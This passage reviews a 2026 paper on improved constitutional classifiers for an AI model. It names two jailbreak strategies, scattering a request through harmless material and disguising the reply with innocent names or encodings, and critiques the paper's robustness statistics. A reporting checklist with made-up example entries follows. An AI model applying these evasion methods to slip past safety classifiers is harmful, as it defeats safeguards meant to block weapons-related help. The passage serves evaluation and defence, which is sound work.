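*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways later attackers got around this design. One is to scatter a request through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and have the model reassemble it. The other is to have the model disguise its reply, for instance by giving sensitive substances innocent names. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a classifier can understand many disguises, including base64, without seeing the prompt, but that disguises are difficult when they make sense only alongside the prompt.

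The attacks degrade the model's answers. Two that combined scattering with disguised output cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two results because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

They address this with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing. In the violin example, a classifier that reads only the reply might find instructions for polishing a violin, but an exchange classifier also reads the message that gives "violin" its meaning. Requests scattered in pieces often became detectable once the model started to combine the pieces in its reply.

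Running a large classifier on every reply is expensive, so the final version works in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks everything at almost no cost. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model, and the system combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one alarming word isn't enough to stop a reply. The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

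| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. The improvement in false refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues suggest when they compare their 0.05% rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, because their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

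The evidence for greater robustness is also weak. At the older design's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, the red-teamers would have found about 3.7 in the final system's 198,000. They would find one or none about 12% of the time even if the final system were no more robust. The target questions and bounties also changed between some tests.

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. These results may not hold against other attackers. Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the version with two language-model stages, but experts outside the programme later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

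Cunningham and colleagues don't give separate results for encoded, scattered and multi-turn attacks, so readers can't tell which the new design handles best. Their tests covered only weapons-related subjects.

### What a test report should state

The table lists the facts to publish alongside any ASR. They include a separate rate for each multi-turn strategy, as Cisco's researchers have called for. The example entries describe the bakery's assistant and are made up.

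| Fact | What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attack budget | Turns, retries, restarts and samples, and what feedback the attacker received | Up to ten turns, three retries per turn, no restarts, five samples; the attacker read every reply but no scores |
| Judge | Name and version, what it read, how it handled encoded replies, and its error rates for single messages and conversations | Read the whole conversation after decoding; wrongly flagged 3 of 100 harmless single replies and 9 of 100 harmless conversations |
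| Text forms | Every encoding and character change, and how often the target could read each one | Base64, read correctly in 96 of 100 harmless requests; Cyrillic look-alikes, 88 of 100 |
| Conversation structures | Single, split or escalating, whether the messages were stored or live, and the date of any stored set | Single message; the same words in five messages; live attacker |
| Guardrails | Which filters, system prompt and tools were on, and how many harmless requests the system refused | Whole suite run with the filter on and off; refused 4% and 1% of harmless requests |

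Each cell of the grid should include the numbers of successes and attempts as well as the percentage, so readers can tell whether a ten-point gap between two structures is based on 200 behaviours or 20.
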